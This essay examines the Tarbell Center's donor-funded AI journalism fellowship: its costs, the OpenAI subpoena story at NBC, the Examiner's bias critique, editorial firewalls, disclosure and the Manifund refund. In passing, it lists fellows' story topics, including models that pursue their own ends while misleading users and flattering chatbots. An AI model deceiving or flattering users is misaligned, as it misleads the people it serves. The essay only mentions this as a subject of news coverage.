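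Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who recommended a $10,000 donation to the programme, had been interviewed by several Tarbell journalists. He found that they were often less experienced than their colleagues but had read the research, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than usual. He stressed that he did not consider them better because they agreed with him. His account is more informative than a satisfaction score, since an interviewee can check an article against the research it describes. But it is one person's experience, from a donor, and good selection could explain the quality of the work as well as good training could.

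Another donor, Marcus Abramovitch, thought Tarbell was the best organisation of its kind but worried that it wanted to grow too fast and had not been very cost-effective, though he admitted to having made few calculations. Under the 2026 plan, stipends for 15 fellows and five senior fellows would come to $1.35 million to $1.75 million at the advertised rates. Adding $800,000 for reporting grants and $500,000 for the newsroom pilot brings the total to about $3 million at most, less than half of the $6.4 million the center wanted to raise. The rest would have to cover training, residencies, *Transformer* and staff, which may be worth the expense.

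In a November 2025 review of nonprofits, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was unsure whether AI journalism needed more investment or whether aspiring AI reporters needed fellowships, because technology reporting was already plentiful and growing. He was still fairly favourable towards the center, describing it as unusual and the sums per person as small, and he would have been happy to see it get considerably more money.

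The center's best reply is that plentiful coverage can still leave out expensive investigations. Its target of 10,000 more stories does little to support that reply, because those stories could add to the coverage that Mowshowitz already had no trouble finding. The center could answer the doubt more directly by showing that editors had turned down a project for lack of money and published it only after Tarbell paid.

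## The dispute over who pays for AI reporting

In 2025, OpenAI objected to who was paying the center's fellows, who were reporting on it and other powerful companies. That October, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI issued the subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Semafor, which broke the news of OpenAI's complaint in December, dated the NBC story to both October and November. Futurism also dates it to October, and the November date appears to be a mistake.

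One recipient, Tyler Johnston, founder of the advocacy group the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety nonprofit Encode, wrote in a widely shared post that the company had subpoenaed him and Encode, and accused it of intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding, as Krietzberg reported in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025).

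OpenAI also complained to NBC privately. Semafor reported that the company objected to who had paid for the story, not to the reporting itself. The Tarbell Center was paying the fellow, and one of the center's donors, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story. NBC added a disclosure to the article without announcing the change.

OpenAI had a fair point, because the institute had an obvious interest in how the story came out and readers could not allow for a connection they did not know about. That would be true of any donor, even one that gave as little as the $150,000 listed in Manifund's database, about 1% of the center's recorded income. But the connection gives little reason to doubt the story, since Kwon had defended the subpoenas rather than denying that they existed.

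Crosson told Semafor it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. His criticism was only partly fair, because Kwon had already given the company's side in public, and NBC could add a disclosure without withdrawing any of the story.

### The case against the fellowship

The *Washington Examiner*, a conservative outlet, published the most detailed attack on the fellowship, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, in November 2025. The strongest version of its argument is that donors can shape coverage without giving anyone secret instructions. Newsrooms are short of money and find it hard to refuse a reporter whose salary someone else pays. The donors mostly belong to a movement that regards advanced AI as a possible catastrophe. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, signed a 2023 statement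 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If such donors can place a dozen or more reporters who take that risk seriously in newsrooms each year, the public will read more coverage of it than editors would have paid for themselves.

The Examiner cited NBC as an example of a strained newsroom. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on its Tarbell fellow. The Examiner did not show that the fellow took over anyone's job, but a reporter who costs the newsroom nothing is easier to keep during layoffs than one on the payroll. Semafor reported that critics of the programme regard it as free labour, and that The Verge treats its fellows largely as junior employees.

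The Examiner also reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. It did not say how many articles it had read or how many dealt with each subject, so readers could not tell what share of the articles covered these topics. It also did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who were covering the same news.

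The subjects it listed included chatbots that might encourage self-harm, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models and the energy use of data centres. Only one of its examples, models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is specific to the fear of losing control of AI. Many reporters with no link to effective altruism write about the others.

The Examiner itself offered a rival explanation, that negative headlines attract more readers. If so, editors would want gloomy stories about AI whoever paid the reporter. The Examiner acknowledged that some fellows had written positive pieces but discounted these because the same people often wrote negative ones. The fellow at the South China Morning Post, for example, reported that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study of how flattering chatbots may harm mental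 health. Any AI reporter might write both stories in a week. A better test would compare the subject and slant of each fellow's articles with those of articles by a colleague on the same desk over the same months, as judged by people who could not see the bylines.

The Examiner's other example from the media is weaker. Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a center-left outlet, for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth, and the outlet later published several pieces critical of AI companies. Those pieces had little to do with the grant's stated purpose, and they may reflect either hidden influence or just the writers' own opinions.

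Max Tani, Semafor's media editor, credited the fellows with newsworthy scoops and noted that some of their work was positive about AI or criticised both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. But with trust in the media at a record low, Tani thought editors might want to hesitate before taking reporters from an outside organisation with a point of view on such a big story. This objection holds even if every article is accurate, because suspicious readers cannot see how the articles were edited.

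Semafor took on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani disclosed this but gave no reason, so Semafor may have acted on principle, or the fellow may have been a poor match.

Newsrooms take money from AI companies too. In September 2026, OpenAI committed another $10 million to an AI fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute and became the only funder of the new round, as Abu-Fadel reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026). Half of the commitment is product credits, which suggests that the programme is more about using AI than investigating it. OpenAI's funding does not answer the objections to Tarbell, but it makes it awkward for the company to criticise outside money in newsrooms.

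### Control of the story

Crosson told the Examiner that fellows and their hosts had "complete autonomy from Tarbell". He gave Semafor a similar answer, saying that the center had a strict firewall and "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". An editorial firewall is a rule that funders have no say over what journalists cover or how.

The center's arrangement has two barriers, one between the donors and the center and another between the center and the newsroom. A donor who wanted to plant a story would have to get past both, and then past an editor who could rewrite or reject it.

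People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company, Vox Media, told Semafor that fellows worked under the outlets' own editors, though they would not discuss the arrangement on the record. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the foundation had no involvement in coverage decisions. All of these people had an interest in the dispute, and Bajekal had also been an executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows. But neither Semafor nor the Examiner reported any case of the center ordering, changing or blocking a story, and the Examiner would surely have reported one if it had found one.

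Money can influence reporters even if no one tells them what to write. The center pays for some fellows to stay a second year and offers grants that former fellows might later apply for, so a fellow has some reason to stay on good terms with it. The center depends on Coefficient Giving for 89% of its recorded income, and the foundation could end most of the center's work by not renewing its grants. A firewall does not reduce this dependence, and the center could do so only by finding other large donors.

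### The choice of reporters and subjects

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, pointed out that the center has already exercised its influence by choosing the fellows. A firewall between donors and articles does not affect this choice, because the center makes it before the fellow writes anything for the host.

The center told applicants that it judged them on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But people disagree about what understanding AI involves. In its 2025 appeal, the center had attributed journalists' doubts about transformative AI largely to their not having studied the evidence. A selector who believes that could sincerely mistake an applicant's scepticism for ignorance. Host newsrooms now interview the finalists, which is a useful check, but they choose from people the center has already approved. The center also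 trains the fellows before they join their hosts.

In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, sawyer (2025), a Tarbell employee, argued that the organisation is not an advocacy group and does not want to promote a single view. Crosson requested the post to advertise two jobs on the fellowship, but did not review it in advance. According to sawyer, Tarbell wants journalists to cover different subjects from a variety of perspectives, and often funds reporting that its staff disagree with or do not consider the most important. The post advised anyone who would find this neutrality frustrating not to apply.

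The post also gives a practical reason to believe this. Most people, sawyer argued, still accept that an event happened if a major newspaper reports it, even when they dislike the paper. That trust is why the center prefers established newsrooms to podcasts or social media. If the center pushed stories on those newsrooms and readers found out, the newsrooms would lose some of the trust that made them worth funding.

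But sawyer limited the argument to plain reports of events. It applied much less to analysis or framing, and it did not mean that a newspaper had chosen the right things to cover. The critics suspect influence in these areas. The same post said that the fellowship's journalists would hold AI companies accountable, investigate emerging risks and "shape how the world understands transformative AI". An organisation can pursue those aims while tolerating disagreement, but the aims imply a view about what deserves attention.

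The job advertisement mentioned more than 2,000 applications. With so many candidates for about 20 places, the center could choose almost any mix of opinions. It could answer Downes by asking applicants how likely they think various AI risks are, hiding the answers from the selectors, and publishing separate averages for accepted and rejected applicants.

Paying for coverage of one subject is normal in nonprofit news. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy* adopts the Institute for Nonprofit News's standards, which separate coverage decisions from all sources of revenue but allow donations for particular topics. A fund for AI journalism is not unusual by this standard, but the standard is meant for a single newsroom, and Tarbell works across dozens. Tarbell once estimated that only a few dozen journalists covered AI full time. If that was roughly right, a cohort of 16 fellows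 was a large addition to the field, and Tarbell's donors had considerable influence over who covered AI, even if they never saw a draft.

The $10 million fund for newsrooms will increase that influence. It seems to have caused no public dispute like the one over the NBC story, although Semafor described the center as close to the AI safety movement when announcing the fund in October 2026. One of the first grants went to an NPR team that covers AI, politics and money, a subject that includes the center's own donors. Semafor noted in its 2025 article on the fellowship that Politico had reported in 2023 on AI fellows in Democratic Senate offices, whose funding came from a group that Open Philanthropy "effectively created". If NPR's team investigates networks like this as readily as the industry's lobbying, that will be good evidence that the grant left it free to choose what to cover.

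### Disclosure to readers

The firewall also did not help readers in the NBC case, because it governed what the center could tell the newsroom, and the problem was what the newsroom had told the public. Other outlets had the same problem. *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026), a Fox News article from August 2026, named Time and The Verge among outlets that were not disclosing their reporters' funding from a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor.

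Moskovitz, the center's largest backer, has a financial interest as well as an ideological one. He invested early in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so a story that harmed OpenAI could in principle benefit him. The fellows' critical stories about Anthropic are evidence against deliberate bias of this kind. Even so, readers of an article about either company would reasonably want to know about the connection.

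NBC's disclosure was about a donor mentioned in the story. If outlets disclose only in such cases, someone has to check every article against the center's donor list, and readers will not learn about donors who have a stake in the subject but are not mentioned. A line under every fellow's byline, naming the center and its main funder, would be simpler and harder to forget. The host newsroom decides what it prints, but the center could require the line as a condition of placement without interfering in the reporting.

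*Transformer*, the center's publication, discloses the funding relationship when it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. Under its policy, funders have no part in choosing stories and do not review them. The publication also claims editorial independence from the center. It accepts no advertising or sponsorship. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover or hold AI-related funds, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company cannot cover that company directly.

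These rules bar reporters from holding shares in AI companies, but as written they do not require disclosure just because a donor has a stake in one. Friendships are exempt too, which matters more in a small field, where reporters, researchers and funders are likely to know one another.

*Transformer* is unusually open about its outlook. It tells readers that AI may be about to reshape society and could pose large-scale risks, that it does not know how likely this is, and that it covers AI "through that lens". Because readers know this outlook, they can make allowances for it. Control over individual stories matters less here than at the Guardian or Time, because the main funder does not need to suggest articles to a publication that already shares its basic concern.

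### The break with Manifund

In September 2026, Crosson announced on Manifund that the center had returned all $28,650 from its appeal there and would no longer raise funds through the site, because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison.

Ellison had run Alameda Research, a trading firm that took billions of dollars from customers of its sister company, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ellison pleaded guilty to fraud in 2022, testified against FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and received a two-year prison sentence in 2024. Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's most prominent donors, so the case was especially embarrassing for organisations that came out of the movement, including the center.

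The center had no complaint about the six donors, who had each given between $50 and $10,000. It credited the refunds to their accounts on Manifund, the platform it was leaving, where they could presumably give the money to other projects. The notice covered only the latest fundraiser. Crosson's account also shows $32,000 from an appeal about two years earlier, with no sign of a refund.

Crosson did not elaborate on the objection, but the most likely reason is reputation. An organisation that pays reporters to investigate powerful companies would look foolish raising money through the employer of someone convicted of one of the largest financial frauds in American history. The refund came to about 0.1% of the center's recorded income, so the stand cost it little.
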